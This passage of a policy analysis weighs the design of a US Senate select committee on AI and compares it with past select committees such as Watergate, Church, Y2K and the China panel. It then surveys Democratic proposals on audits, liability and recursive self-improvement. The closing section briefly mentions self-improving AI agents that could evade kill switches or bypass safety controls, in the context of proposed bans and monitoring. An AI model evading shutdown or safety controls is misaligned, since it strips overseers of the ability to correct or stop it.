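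Without such a deal, adding the AI committee to the package could be a mistake. A resolution naming committee members is privileged, so the leader can bring it up at almost any time, but senators can still debate it at length. Until the Senate adopts it, the old committee members keep their power to act. In early 2021, Republicans kept chairing committees for two weeks after losing the majority while the leaders argued over the organizing resolution. Schumer won't want a fight over a new panel to let Cruz keep chairing the Commerce Committee.

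With enough support, the process can be quick. Trent Lott of Mississippi introduced the 2004 resolution on October 1, the Rules Committee approved it 12 to 0 on October 5, and the Senate adopted it 79 to 6 on October 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (2004). But the September 11 commission had already told Congress to fix its oversight, and a bipartisan group of senators had negotiated the details.

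S.Res. 400 took longer. The Government Operations Committee approved a strong version in February 1976. Other committees objected, senators negotiated a compromise, and the Senate debated it for four days before adopting it 72 to 22 on May 19, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative History of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*. Creating an AI committee would probably take closer to three months than eight days, because some of the senators who would lose jurisdiction have already complained.

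### Bills or studies

The most important choice is whether the Senate will refer bills to the committee. S.Res. 400 gave the Intelligence Committee legislative jurisdiction over the CIA and the intelligence work of other agencies, including the bills that authorize their budgets. The sponsors first wanted the committee to lead on all of this, but in the compromise they agreed that it would share most of this jurisdiction with older committees.

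If the Intelligence Committee approves a bill that touches another committee's subject, that committee's chair can ask to review it for up to 10 days, a limit that the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 445* (2004) reduced from 30. The Senate's majority or minority leader can ask for five more days. If the second committee does nothing in that time, the bill automatically moves on without it. Under the resolution, the second committee can propose amendments but can't rewrite the text. In 2004 the main exception was legislation on the CIA, which other committees had no right to review.

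An AI committee could use the same structure. The Senate might give it sole control of bills on frontier model testing and the federal office that does it, while letting Judiciary review any bill that changes liability law. The Senate would gain a chair who works on AI every day and can put a bill on its calendar. Commerce would lose the most jurisdiction, because it covers science and technology policy, standards, and the regulation of consumer products.

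Other chairs would bargain for exceptions, and the 2004 resolution shows how extensive these can be. It nominally gave one committee responsibility for the Department of Homeland Security, but Commerce kept the Coast Guard and airport security, Judiciary kept the Secret Service, and Finance kept customs revenue. Rundquist and Davis cite press reports that most of the department's functions would remain outside the new committee's jurisdiction. The Senate also voted 74 to 23 against letting the Intelligence Committee control spending on the agencies it oversees, although the September 11 commission had recommended combining those powers.

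An AI committee that starts out covering everything from chips to copyright would probably end up with a much narrower jurisdiction. That might be fine, because a narrow committee that controls the rules for frontier models would be more useful than a broad one that needs permission from eight committee chairs.

The House has tried select committees that handle bills. The Congressional Research Service's *House Ad Hoc Select Committees with Legislative Authority* examines four of them, one on offshore drilling, one on energy and two on homeland security. In each case supporters made an argument very close to the one about AI, that too many committees claimed the subject for the House to legislate efficiently without a new one.

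No chair loses formal authority to the Aging Committee because it never receives a bill. A committee of this kind is easier to create but also much easier to ignore. Gallego's proposal is closer to this model, though the two parties would share leadership.

### Who can issue a subpoena

Founding resolutions usually give select committees subpoena power. Even the Aging Committee has it, so a committee with little power over legislation can still demand a company's documents.

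The resolution, or the committee's own rules, must also settle who can approve a subpoena. Letting the chair act alone would be fastest, but it would leave the minority without a say. Requiring the top Republican's consent would give the minority a veto. The Intelligence Committee takes a middle approach, in which the committee authorizes a subpoena and then the chairman, the vice chairman or a member the chairman picks can issue it. On an AI committee with a Democratic majority, this would let Democrats authorize subpoenas without Republican votes if none of their own members defected.

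Giving a select committee subpoena power wouldn't reduce any other committee's authority, but other chairs could lose their priority in calling witnesses. A company might receive requests from the Commerce Committee and the AI committee in the same week, and it would have good reason to cooperate with whichever asked for less.

A committee also needs the full Senate's help to enforce a subpoena if someone refuses to comply. The Senate can ask the Justice Department to prosecute or sue in federal court. In September 2024 it agreed by unanimous consent to hold Ralph de la Torre, a hospital executive, in criminal contempt for ignoring a subpoena from the health committee. The law on civil suits excludes most cases against federal officials acting in their official capacity. The threat of enforcement is therefore more serious for an AI company than for a cabinet secretary, especially since the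 Justice Department answers to the president.

### Seats and the chair

The Intelligence Committee can have up to 15 voting members. Eight of those seats go to members of the Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary committees, two from each. An AI committee could reserve seats for members of Commerce, Judiciary and Banking in the same way. The chairs of those committees would lose less influence because some of their members would help write the bills, but those members would also bring their committees' disputes over jurisdiction into the new committee.

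The majority party has only one more seat than the minority on the Intelligence Committee, however many senators it has. The same rule would make almost no difference to Democrats on a 15-member AI committee. They will hold 56 percent of the Senate, equivalent to 8.4 of 15 seats, so they could expect an 8–7 split anyway. The rule would matter more on a larger committee. With 19 members, the number in the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Committee Rules*, a proportional split would be 11–8, and a one-seat margin would reduce it to 10–9.

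With an 8–7 split, a single Democrat could defeat a bill in committee by voting with the Republicans. This could easily happen, because several of the new Democratic senators come from conservative states. The narrow margin might also force the chair to negotiate with Republicans early, before the bill needs 60 votes on the floor. An even split, which the Senate uses for its ethics committee, would increase the pressure to negotiate but would let either party block any committee action.

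In most committees, the top minority member is called the ranking member and has only modest formal powers. If the chair is away, the most senior majority member present runs the meeting. The Intelligence Committee instead has a vice chairman from the minority, who runs meetings when the chairman is away. Since 2004, the majority leader has picked the chairman and the minority leader has picked the vice chairman, so seniority matters less. If Democrats copied this arrangement for an AI committee, Schumer would pick its top Democrat without the caucus having its usual say.

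Senate rules would narrow his choice. A senator cannot chair more than one standing, select or special committee, so Cantwell or Warren would have to give up a much larger committee to lead this one. Hickenlooper, Luján and Gallego would not face that problem, as none of them appears to be in line to chair another full committee.

Another rule limits senators to two major, or category "A", committees. The Senate put Intelligence in that category in 2004, which made a seat on it more prestigious but raised the question of whether members would have to leave another committee. Senators often get waivers. Exempting an AI committee from the limit would attract more volunteers, but they might spend less time on its work.

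### Money and staff

Most of a committee's budget comes from a funding resolution that starts in the Rules Committee. The *Omnibus Committee Funding Resolution for 1997 and 1998* authorized $51.9 million for the year beginning in March 1998, covering the standing committees as well as Indian Affairs, Aging and Intelligence. Unless the Senate increases the total, a new committee's budget comes out of the other committees' budgets.

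David Pryor of Arkansas, then chairman of the Senate Aging Committee, once said that it "represents only 1.9%" of Senate committee budgets, according to Pink Sheet's *Senate Special Committee on Aging*. The same share of the 1998 total would have been about $1 million. Even allowing for inflation, that would pay for very few people who can judge a test of a frontier model, since they could earn far more at an AI company.

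Pryor was defending the committee against two amendments to the funding resolution that would have abolished it. The Senate rejected them 68 to 30 and 56 to 43. He said closing the committee would make the drug industry's trade association "the happiest group in town". Both Democratic senators from New Jersey, a state with many drug companies, voted to close it. An AI committee that annoyed the AI industry could face a similar vote each time its funding came up for renewal.

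Control of the staff matters nearly as much as the size of the budget. On the Intelligence Committee, the vice chairman, who comes from the minority party, controls at least 40 percent of the money for personnel. The ordinary rule lets the minority ask for at least a third. Each Intelligence member also chooses one aide to join the committee's staff. Copying the 60–40 split would give Republicans their own technical advisers and make them less dependent on Democratic staff or company lobbyists, but the Democratic chair would lose some control over hiring.

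Borrowing experts might be quicker than hiring them. A committee can borrow staff from a federal agency, including the office that tests AI models, but it needs written permission from the Rules Committee. The GAO can also lend an employee for up to a year. A founding resolution could approve such loans in advance, which would take a small power away from the Rules Committee and could save the select committee weeks.

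### Secrets

Some of the most important evidence on frontier models is classified, including some work on how AI could help with cyberattacks or weapons. S.Res. 400 requires Intelligence Committee staff to have security clearances and to agree in writing not to reveal what they learn. It also declares that agencies should keep the committee "fully and currently informed", the same phrase as in the law on the atomic energy committee. Congress put a version of that duty into law in 1980. A Senate resolution can't create such a duty because it binds only the Senate.

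S.Res. 400 has a procedure for publishing classified information over the president's objection. The committee first votes to release the information, then notifies the president. Since 2004, it has also had to consult the Senate's two leaders before giving that notice. If the president objects, the full Senate can decide whether to release the information. An AI committee with this power could release a classified finding that a model was dangerous. The Intelligence and Armed Services committees would probably resist sharing their access to classified information, and some agencies might tell a committee less if it had the power to publish.

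Senate committees normally have to meet in public, but they can vote to close a meeting that would reveal classified information or some kinds of confidential business information. A company may be more willing to show senators how a model failed a test if the session is closed. But closed sessions would also bring back the secrecy that Warren and Hawley objected to at Schumer's first forum, so the resolution could require the committee to publish a summary afterwards.

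### An end date

An AI committee could be temporary and expire with the 120th Congress on January 3, 2029, unlike the Intelligence and Aging committees, which have no end date. This would reassure other chairs that any authority they gave up would return to them. A deadline might also get members to finish a bill.

Two years is short for a committee that first has to hire staff, and the best hires might start looking for other jobs in mid-2028. A permanent committee could build knowledge over several generations of models, but it would be much harder to close if it became too friendly with the industry. A fair compromise would be to let the committee expire after four years unless the Senate voted to renew it, which would allow for a first year spent hiring.

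### One bill, three routes

Giella reported that Van Hollen's plan included "mandatory, independent evaluation" of leading AI companies. Suppose a senator introduces a short bill in 2027 that requires outside testing of each frontier model before release. The Senate's parliamentarian advises sending it to the Commerce Committee because its main subject is technical testing.

The table shows three routes the bill could take to a final Senate vote: through the Commerce Committee, through a select committee with the Intelligence Committee's powers, or through a select committee that can only make recommendations. It assumes that both select committees already exist. "Stall" marks a point where the bill can stop.

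| Step | Commerce | Select committee with bills | Recommending committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select committee holds hearings on testing | – | – | Stall |
| Select committee votes for a recommendation | – | – | Stall |
| Senator introduces the bill | Goes to Commerce | Goes to select committee | Goes to Commerce |
| Chair schedules a hearing and markup | Stall | Stall | Stall |
| Committee votes to report the bill | Stall | Stall | Stall |
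| Commerce reviews the bill | – | Delay only | – |
| Leader finds floor time | Stall | Stall | Stall |
| 60 votes to take up the bill | Stall | Stall | Stall |
| 60 votes to end debate on the bill | Stall | Stall | Stall |
| Final vote | Stall | Stall | Stall |
| **Total steps** | **7** | **8** | **9** |
| **Places to stall** | **6** | **6** | **8** |

A select committee with power over bills would add a step but no new place for a bill to stall, because Commerce's review would have a time limit. The limit of ten Senate session days can take two or three calendar weeks, which is tolerable. If the founding resolution left out the automatic deadline, Commerce could hold the bill indefinitely, and the number of places where it could stall would rise to seven.

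The recommending committee does worst, though the two extra steps are optional. Any senator could introduce the bill on the first day, and Commerce could approve it without waiting for advice. But senators who dislike the bill might say they want to see the recommendations first.

A bill that goes through the Commerce Committee can stall at six points, four of them on the Senate floor, where a select committee has no power. Hickenlooper's bill on outside evaluation passed Commerce in 2024 but went no further.

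Commerce also looks like a fairly good place to start with this bill. Cantwell released an AI framework in October that included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). She may prefer her own version, but she is unlikely to refuse a markup on the subject. Senators could send her the bill in January, while a select committee could not take it up until the Senate passed a resolution creating the committee, which could be filibustered.

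The power to report bills would matter more for a proposal that no current chair wants to take up. A limit on recursive self-improvement might be one such proposal. It would need a lot of technical work, give senators little to show voters quickly, and anger some very rich companies, so a chair who also handles airlines and fisheries could easily put it off.

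## What earlier select committees achieved

Supporters of a select committee on AI expect it to produce faster, or at least better, results than the existing committees would. Congress has created many select committees since the 1970s, with very different results. One helped the House pass a large bill in 37 days, while another worked for nearly four years and the main bill on its subject died in the Senate.

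The table compares eight earlier select committees. The last column shows the number of months from each committee's creation to the main law connected with it, though some of the connections are loose.

| Committee | Created | Support for creating it | Could report bills | Main law | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, Watergate | February 1973 | 77–0 | No | Campaign finance limits | 20 |
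| Senate, intelligence (Church) | January 1975 | 82–4 | No | Warrants for domestic spying | 45 |
| House, energy | April 1977 | Voice vote | Yes | Five energy laws | 19 |
| Senate, Year 2000 | April 1998 | Unanimous | No | Legal protection for companies that share information | 7 |
| House, homeland security | June 2002 | Voice vote | Yes | New department | 5 |
| House, climate | March 2007 | All but one Democrat; many Republicans opposed | No | None | – |
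| House, climate | January 2019 | Almost entirely Democrats | No | Clean energy subsidies | 43 |
| House, China | January 2023 | 365–65 | No | Sale or ban of TikTok | 15 |

The strongest committee Hickenlooper might want is a temporary one that can report bills. Both of the earlier committees with that power were in the House, so these Senate cases don't show how one would work in the Senate.

### Watergate

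The Senate created the Watergate committee to investigate the burglary of the Democratic Party's headquarters and the conduct of the 1972 presidential campaign. Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts had proposed the committee and, as its sponsor, would traditionally have led it. Majority Leader Mike Mansfield worried that Kennedy's presidential hopes would make the committee look partisan, according to the U.S. Senate's *Select Committee on Presidential Campaign Activities*. Mansfield gave the job to Sam Ervin of North Carolina, who was 76 and had no such hopes. The committee had four Democrats and three Republicans, subpoena power, and a budget of $500,000.

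The committee's most important discovery came when Alexander Butterfield, a former White House aide, revealed that President Richard Nixon had been secretly taping conversations. The committee subpoenaed the tapes and then sued for them, but a court dismissed the suit and the committee never got them. The special prosecutor won the tapes in a separate case, and Nixon resigned in August 1974.

In October 1974, Congress limited campaign contributions and set up public funding for presidential campaigns. In 1978 it required senior officials to disclose their finances and created a way to appoint special prosecutors. The Senate Watergate committee had recommended action in both areas. Its recommendations can't explain the 1974 law, though, because the Senate passed its version in April and the committee's final report came out in June.

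The hearings probably did more. They ran live on television, and within a month 97 percent of Americans had heard of Watergate. That is good evidence for Hickenlooper's "constant spotlight" argument, although few AI hearings will include testimony as gripping as that of a president's lawyer accusing him of a cover-up.

### The Church Committee and its House twin

In December 1974 The New York Times reported that the CIA had been spying on anti-war activists. The Senate responded a month later by creating a select committee under Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat. Its staff, which peaked at 150, helped interview about 800 witnesses and review 110,000 documents, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. The committee uncovered programs unknown to the public, including two in which the National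 Security Agency monitored messages to and from the United States.

Advocates want something close to this for AI, with expert staff reading the internal records of secretive organizations. But Church was investigating government agencies, and President Gerald Ford had promised to cooperate. AI companies, which can afford very good lawyers, have made no such promise.

The Church Committee made 96 recommendations in April 1976. Three weeks later the Senate created its permanent intelligence committee, and in 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which set up a special court to issue warrants for wiretaps. Both the intelligence committee and the court still exist. The law took almost four years from the start of the inquiry, so the Church Committee is much better evidence that select committees can produce good results than that they can produce them quickly.

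Church also announced in March 1976, before the final report was out, that he was running for president, and critics dismissed the inquiry as a way to promote his campaign. Two of the committee's five Republicans, John Tower and Barry Goldwater, refused to sign the report.

A House select committee investigated the same agencies that year, and it went badly. Its first chairman lost his colleagues' trust when they learned that he had known about CIA abuses and kept quiet. His replacement, Otis Pike of New York, spent months fighting the Ford administration over secret documents. In January 1976 the House voted 246 to 124 to keep Pike's report from the public, and it didn't set up a permanent intelligence committee until 1977.

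The Church and Pike committees investigated the same scandal, and Democrats controlled both chambers, so neither factor explains why their results differed. The most likely explanations are the choice of chairman and Church's early agreement with Ford over access, neither of which a founding resolution can guarantee.

### The Year 2000 problem

Many older computers stored years as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican, began investigating this as chairman of a Banking subcommittee, which held nine hearings but had little influence outside finance. Public companies were supposed to tell investors about the risk, but most said very little. Some told the staff privately that they would rather pay a fine than see their share price fall.

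Bennett and Christopher Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, took the problem to the Senate's leaders, who cleared the way for a special committee, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. The committee had seven regular members, and Nextgov's *Senate moves to form Year 2000 committee* (1998) reported a budget of $1 million. Because the committee couldn't act on bills, the leaders picked senators who also sat on committees that could, such as Judiciary and Armed Services.

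The committee held 35 hearings and sent hundreds of letters. Its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), credits the letters with moving the problem from companies' technicians to their top managers. The committee also claims a part in two laws. Bennett introduced the Senate bill behind the first, an October 1998 law that limited companies' liability for honest statements about their readiness. Dodd helped pass the second, a July 1999 law that discouraged lawsuits over computer failures.

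So a committee with no power over bills can help produce a law in less than seven months. But both of these laws protected companies, so companies wanted them, while most of the AI safety bills would give companies new duties. The existing committees could also act on the Year 2000 problem on their own. The Congressional Research Service's *The Year 2000 Computer Problem* (1999) lists a separate law that let all financial regulators examine banks' preparations, which President Bill Clinton signed two weeks before the special committee was created.

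January 1, 2000 passed with only minor failures. The committee concluded that the estimated $100 billion Americans had spent was justified. It also admitted that the low level of disruption abroad was "somewhat surprising", since many countries had started late and done much less. It suggested several reasons, including last-minute repairs and a switch to manual operation. Those explanations may be right, but the committee was judging its own work, and nobody can test what would have happened without the repairs. An AI committee would have the same trouble proving that it had prevented a disaster.

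The Senate's Y2K committee closed on February 29, 2000, the date the Senate had set. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* treated this as a small miracle for a temporary committee. The committee's closure is at least one counterexample for chairs who fear that an AI committee would never give back its jurisdiction.

### Five weeks in 2002

President George W. Bush proposed a Department of Homeland Security on June 6, 2002, nine months after the September 11 attacks. The House created a select committee on June 19 to handle the bill. The committee had nine members, all party leaders, and borrowed its staff.

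Twelve standing committees got the 2002 homeland security bill first, but they had only until July 12 and could send their recommendations only to the select committee. Steny Hoyer, a Maryland Democrat, said Congress had about nine legislative days to consider moving more than 160,000 federal employees, and called it a "rush to judgment" (Congressional Record, *Establishing the Select Committee on Homeland Security*, 2002).

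The select committee finished its markup in one day, July 19. It ignored many of the standing committees' changes, stayed close to the White House plan and approved the bill 5 to 4 along party lines, according to the Congressional Research Service. The House passed it a week later, 295 to 132.

This is the best case for speed, but the House has tools that the Senate lacks. The speaker can give committees a deadline, and the majority can limit debate and amendments by adopting a rule for each bill. In the Senate, the same bill stalled for months over the union and civil service rights of the new department's workers. The Senate passed it on November 19, after an election that cost Democrats their majority. By then Bush had largely gotten what he wanted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security* (2003).

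A select committee helped the House pass President Jimmy Carter's energy plan in August 1977, less than four months after the committee was created. The Senate then split the plan into five bills, and negotiations lasted until October 1978. A bill on offshore drilling took even longer, more than three years and two Congresses, but this time the House caused the delay. The Senate passed its own version first both times, according to the Congressional Research Service. In September 1976, the House ended the first attempt by voting 198 to 194 to send the negotiated compromise back.

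A Senate AI committee would start in the chamber that delayed the homeland security and energy bills. Its chair could move a bill through committee quickly but couldn't speed up the later stages. House Majority Leader Dick Armey of Texas moved a bill through committee quickly in 2002, when he led the homeland security committee.

The 2002 committee may still be a useful model for Schumer. Its main job was to merge the work of 12 committees into one bill, and his promised "comprehensive legislation" will require the same kind of merging. A panel of party leaders and committee chairs could do this in a few weeks and then disband. It would not provide the constant spotlight Hickenlooper wants, but the existing chairs would have less reason to fear it.

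Moving quickly also had a downside. The new department absorbed the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which responded very poorly to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Congress rewrote the part of the law covering the agency a year later. More time in 2002 might not have prevented this, but Hoyer's worry about speed looks reasonable in hindsight.

### Two climate committees that could only recommend

Democrats won both chambers in November 2006, and the new House speaker, Nancy Pelosi, wanted a select committee on global warming. John Dingell of Michigan, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee and was a longtime ally of Detroit's carmakers, said such committees were as useful as "feathers on a fish." The House created the committee but gave it no power over bills.

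Republicans complained about the committee's cost of $3.7 million over two years. Tom Cole of Oklahoma said it had "no duties, no responsibilities, no legislative priorities," according to The Washington Times (2007). His claim about duties was unfair. Under its Democratic chairman, Edward Markey, the committee held 80 hearings and briefings by the end of 2010, according to GovInfo's *Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming*.

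The bigger change came in November 2008, when House Democrats replaced Dingell with Henry Waxman of California, who strongly supported cutting emissions. Some people then thought the select committee was no longer necessary, according to EESI, a nonprofit that works on energy and the environment. They had a point, since within eight months Waxman's committee had written a major climate bill and the House had passed it, 219 to 212. Markey cowrote it, but as a subcommittee chairman under Waxman. The Senate never voted on the bill, and Republicans closed the select committee when they took over the House in 2011.

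Pelosi tried again in 2019 with the House Select Committee on the Climate Crisis. It had nine Democrats and six Republicans, and it could investigate and make recommendations but not act on bills, according to its *Report on the Activities of the Select Committee on Climate Crisis* (2020). One of the Democrats was then-Congressman Ben Ray Luján, who asked for a Senate committee on AI in September 2026.

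In June 2020 the Democratic staff published a plan with 715 recommendations. The Hill's *House climate crisis panel outlines milestones ahead of likely dissolution* reported that, according to members, more than 300 of them had become law by December 2022. That is more than 40 percent, which would be a very high success rate if the committee had caused those recommendations to become law.

The House climate committee's plan mostly didn't produce the laws credited to it, or at least the number of recommendations enacted can't show that it did. *Solving the Climate Crisis 2022* (Office of Rep. Kathy Castor, 2022) lists those laws, which include the infrastructure law, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the annual defense and spending bills. Other committees wrote them, and several would have passed in some form anyway. Some of the plan's 715 recommendations were bound to match provisions in these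 laws. A fair test would trace individual provisions back to the plan and ask the people who drafted them where they got the idea.

The largest of these laws, the Inflation Reduction Act, also passed without a Republican vote. Democrats used budget reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the filibuster but is limited to taxes, spending and debt. Most rules on testing AI models wouldn't qualify.

Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat on the committee, asked where else in the House a full conversation about climate ever happened, according to E&E News. Advocates of an AI committee make much the same argument, and they are probably right that a committee would improve the conversation. But the 2007 committee held such discussions for four years, and Congress did not enact a climate law in that time.

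### The China committee and TikTok

Republicans let the climate committee expire in January 2023 and created a committee on competition with China the same month. Most House Democrats voted for it. The China committee could issue subpoenas but not report bills, so its formal powers were not much greater than those of the climate committees.

The chairman of the House select committee on China, Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin, and its top Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, introduced a bill on March 5, 2024 to ban TikTok from American app stores unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill two days later, 50 to 0, and the House passed it on March 13, 352 to 65. House leaders then attached a revised version, with more time for a sale, to a foreign aid package that the Senate was very unlikely to reject. The package became law on April 24.

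The two-day figure is misleading, because Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi had spent months negotiating the text in private, with help from the Justice Department. Their committee was nearly 14 months old by then. Still, TikTok bills from other members had failed in 2023, including a Senate bill from Mark Warner and John Thune, so the two leaders do seem to have solved a problem that the usual committees had not.

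This is the best precedent for Gallego's design. Leaders from both parties wrote a bill together and gave it to a standing committee that was ready to act. It helped that the target was a Chinese-owned app with few supporters in Congress. American AI companies have many more, and several members who would readily punish ByteDance, TikTok's owner, will hesitate to slow down OpenAI or Anthropic.

President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcing the law in 2025, after the Supreme Court had upheld it. He could do the same with any AI law that the 120th Congress passes, since he will be in charge of enforcing it.

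### What researchers have found

Little systematic research has examined whether select committees work. The most relevant study, published by the Congressional Research Service in 2009, compares the four House select committees since 1974 that had power over bills. It covers 18 features, such as who chose the members, whether the committee had a deadline and who controlled the text that reached the floor.

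The Congressional Research Service concluded that a select committee can make the committee stage more efficient and produce a more coherent bill, but cannot guarantee that the bill will move quickly afterwards. It identified five things that might help: creation by both parties, support from leaders, support from the standing committees, enough time and a single purpose.

That list is sensible, but the study can't really test it. At least one of each committee's bills became law, so there are no failures to compare the four with. The study also doesn't compare their bills with similar ones that went through ordinary committees in the same years. The 2002 committee, the fastest of the four, did not have enough time by Hoyer's standard.

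In *Government by Investigation* (2014), the political scientist Paul Light studied a larger sample, 100 major investigations by Congress and presidents between 1945 and 2012. The longer and more thorough investigations generally had more impact, which fits the Church Committee well. But Light picked the most significant investigations, and standing committees or outside commissions ran many of them, so his results are weak evidence of what a typical select committee achieves.

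The eight cases in the table suggest that power over bills matters less than it appears to. The Year 2000 and China committees both did well without it because their leaders could introduce bills themselves and a standing committee was willing to take them up. Markey's committee faced a hostile standing committee chair, Dingell, and its 80 hearings and briefings couldn't make up for that. Dingell denied Markey power over bills in 2007 because it would have helped him a great deal.

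Support from both parties fits the results better. All six committees that began with it were followed by a law on their subject within four years. Of the two that began without it, one was followed by no climate law and the other by laws that could have passed with few or none of its recommendations. Eight cases is a tiny sample, though, and the committees themselves might have added very little. If nearly everyone in Congress already wants to act on a problem, they will vote for a committee and later for a law.

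Bipartisan support at the start doesn't guarantee cooperation later, either. The Republican leader supported the 1977 energy committee, but Democrats then met privately before each session to decide which amendments to allow, and Republicans protested that the majority had excluded them. House Democrats had enough votes to proceed without Republicans. A Senate committee that behaved the same way would lose the four Republicans it needs.

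### Forgotten committees and convenient crises

Lists of famous select committees make such committees look more effective than they are, because people remember the successes and the spectacles. Advocates of an AI committee are more likely to cite Watergate than the House Select Committee on Hunger, which the House let expire in 1993 along with long-running select committees on aging, narcotics and children. The House committee on the Benghazi attack worked for more than two years and is mainly remembered for discovering Hillary Clinton's private email server. The table above has some of this bias toward well-known committees, even though it includes two on climate.

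Most of the successes also followed a crisis or faced a deadline. Watergate, the revelations about the CIA and September 11 were crises, and the year 2000 date change could not be postponed. But a crisis can push Congress to act even without a select committee. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, 45 days after September 11, and no select committee handled it.

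Even in the homeland security case, President Bush's support probably did more for the bill than the House select committee did. Joseph Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a Senate bill for a new department in October 2001, but it made little progress until Bush, who had opposed the idea, changed his mind the following June. The House created its committee within two weeks of that change.

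Congress will face no fixed deadline of this kind on AI in January 2027. Many people have warned about AI, including some inside the companies, but the warnings about climate change in 2007 were also serious and well informed. A major AI disaster would change this quickly. A committee that already had expert staff could then save Congress weeks and perhaps stop it from passing a foolish law. Preparing for such a disaster is a good reason to create the committee early, but Hickenlooper hasn't made that argument.

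### The closest matches for 2027

The Year 2000 committee had the subject closest to AI. It dealt with a technical problem inside thousands of private companies. No standing committee covered the problem, and many executives preferred not to discuss it. The committee's members made progress using only letters and public hearings. But the companies wanted their computers to work on January 1 as much as the Senate did, and they knew how to fix them. AI companies don't want their models to cause a catastrophe either, but each has a strong commercial reason to keep developing them, and nobody has a complete fix.

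On design, the China committee is the one to copy, at least if Democrats take Gallego's advice and share the leadership.

The current politics look most like those of 2007, when Democrats had just won both chambers in a midterm and a Republican president had two years left. The party's leaders wanted to show voters that they took a long-term danger seriously, and powerful American industries opposed strict rules. The select committee kept the subject in the news, but serious legislation came only after there was a new committee chair and a new president.

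A select committee on AI has somewhat better prospects, for two reasons. Cantwell, who is in line to chair Commerce, already supports a federal role in testing AI models, so a committee that can only recommend legislation wouldn't face the kind of resistance Dingell put up. Thune has said that guardrails on frontier models make sense to him, and few Republican leaders said anything like that about carbon limits in 2007. But a supportive Commerce chair makes a select committee less necessary, as Waxman's arrival did in 2008.

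If Schumer creates a select committee, the easiest precedent to follow is Mansfield's choice of Ervin. Political reporters have often named Gallego, who wrote the most detailed proposal, as a possible presidential candidate in 2028, which puts him in roughly the same position as Kennedy in 1973. Hickenlooper, who is 74 and gave up a presidential campaign in 2019, would be a safer choice.

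## The AI rules Senate Democrats agree and disagree on

Whichever committee takes on AI will have to decide what AI companies must do and what happens if they refuse. In their November letters, Hickenlooper and Van Hollen both want independent evaluation, accountable companies and protection against AI-assisted attacks. They may agree less than this suggests, because each of those phrases could describe a strict law or a mild one.

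### What the two letters share

In the letter his office published, Senator Hickenlooper asks for policies that "support a robust third-party evaluation ecosystem". His own VET AI Act would fit that description, but companies could choose whether to comply. Giella reported that Van Hollen wants evaluation to be mandatory.

Cantwell also wants it to be mandatory, and adds a standard that models must meet. Under her plan, described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), the federal standards agency, NIST, would write safety standards, and a company could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. Her view probably matters more than either letter because she is in line to chair the Commerce Committee.

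Moderate Democrats may like a business argument for audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that good audits would let people invest in and use frontier AI with more confidence, especially in high-stakes parts of the economy.

The senators are less specific about accountability. Hickenlooper wants "clear rules of the road", which could mean anything from public reports to large fines. Van Hollen wants to make developers liable for their products and the risks they create, so presumably people could sue over harm caused by a model.

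Senate Democrats agree most firmly about the risks of cyberattacks and weapons. Hickenlooper names both cyber and biological risks, while Van Hollen's reply, as Giella reports it, focuses more on hacking. Cantwell's standards would cover both, along with chemical and nuclear threats. Even Cruz said in September that he was working with Thune and Klobuchar on biological and nuclear risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The harder question in those talks was who should run the safety tests.

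Outside groups have pressed senators to commit to specific AI rules. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organizations wrote to Thune, Schumer and the rest of the Senate. They called for binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies, mandatory independent audits, and continued freedom for states to pass stricter laws. The signers ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

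The groups called these demands a minimum. Hickenlooper's letter doesn't commit him to any of them. Van Hollen's reply clearly meets the demand on audits.

### AI already does much of the research

Hickenlooper and Van Hollen are similarly cautious about banning recursive self-improvement, but Van Hollen's version of the ban is narrower. According to Giella, it covers only the kinds that could let AI agents evade kill switches and other shutdown mechanisms.

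A broader ban could cover a lot of everyday work. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's October report on Anthropic's securities filing. In a September post, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

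These numbers measure different things. Writing code isn't the same as deciding what to build, and people still supervised the research that Claude led. Anthropic's estimate also relies on ratings from its own models, so it would be a poor basis for a fine, let alone a prison sentence.

But they are good enough to show the problem with a fixed percentage. If Congress had capped the share of a company's research that AI could lead at 10 percent in February, the limit would have looked generous, and Anthropic would have been over it by August.

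### Possible definitions of self-improvement

A bill from two House members, Democrat George Whitesides of California and Republican Pat Harrigan of North Carolina, would monitor AI self-improvement rather than ban it. Federal evaluators could ask companies for their estimates of how much work happens without a person checking it, and for the methods behind those estimates, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. The evaluators would also test whether a model can do AI research by itself. Under a similar proposal in ARI's blueprint, companies would disclose how people oversee automated research and report any major change within four business days.

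Van Hollen and Cantwell focus on control. Cantwell would give extra scrutiny to systems capable of "self-improvement that may bypass safety controls". Hawley and Blumenthal's bill includes much the same idea in its definition of superintelligence.

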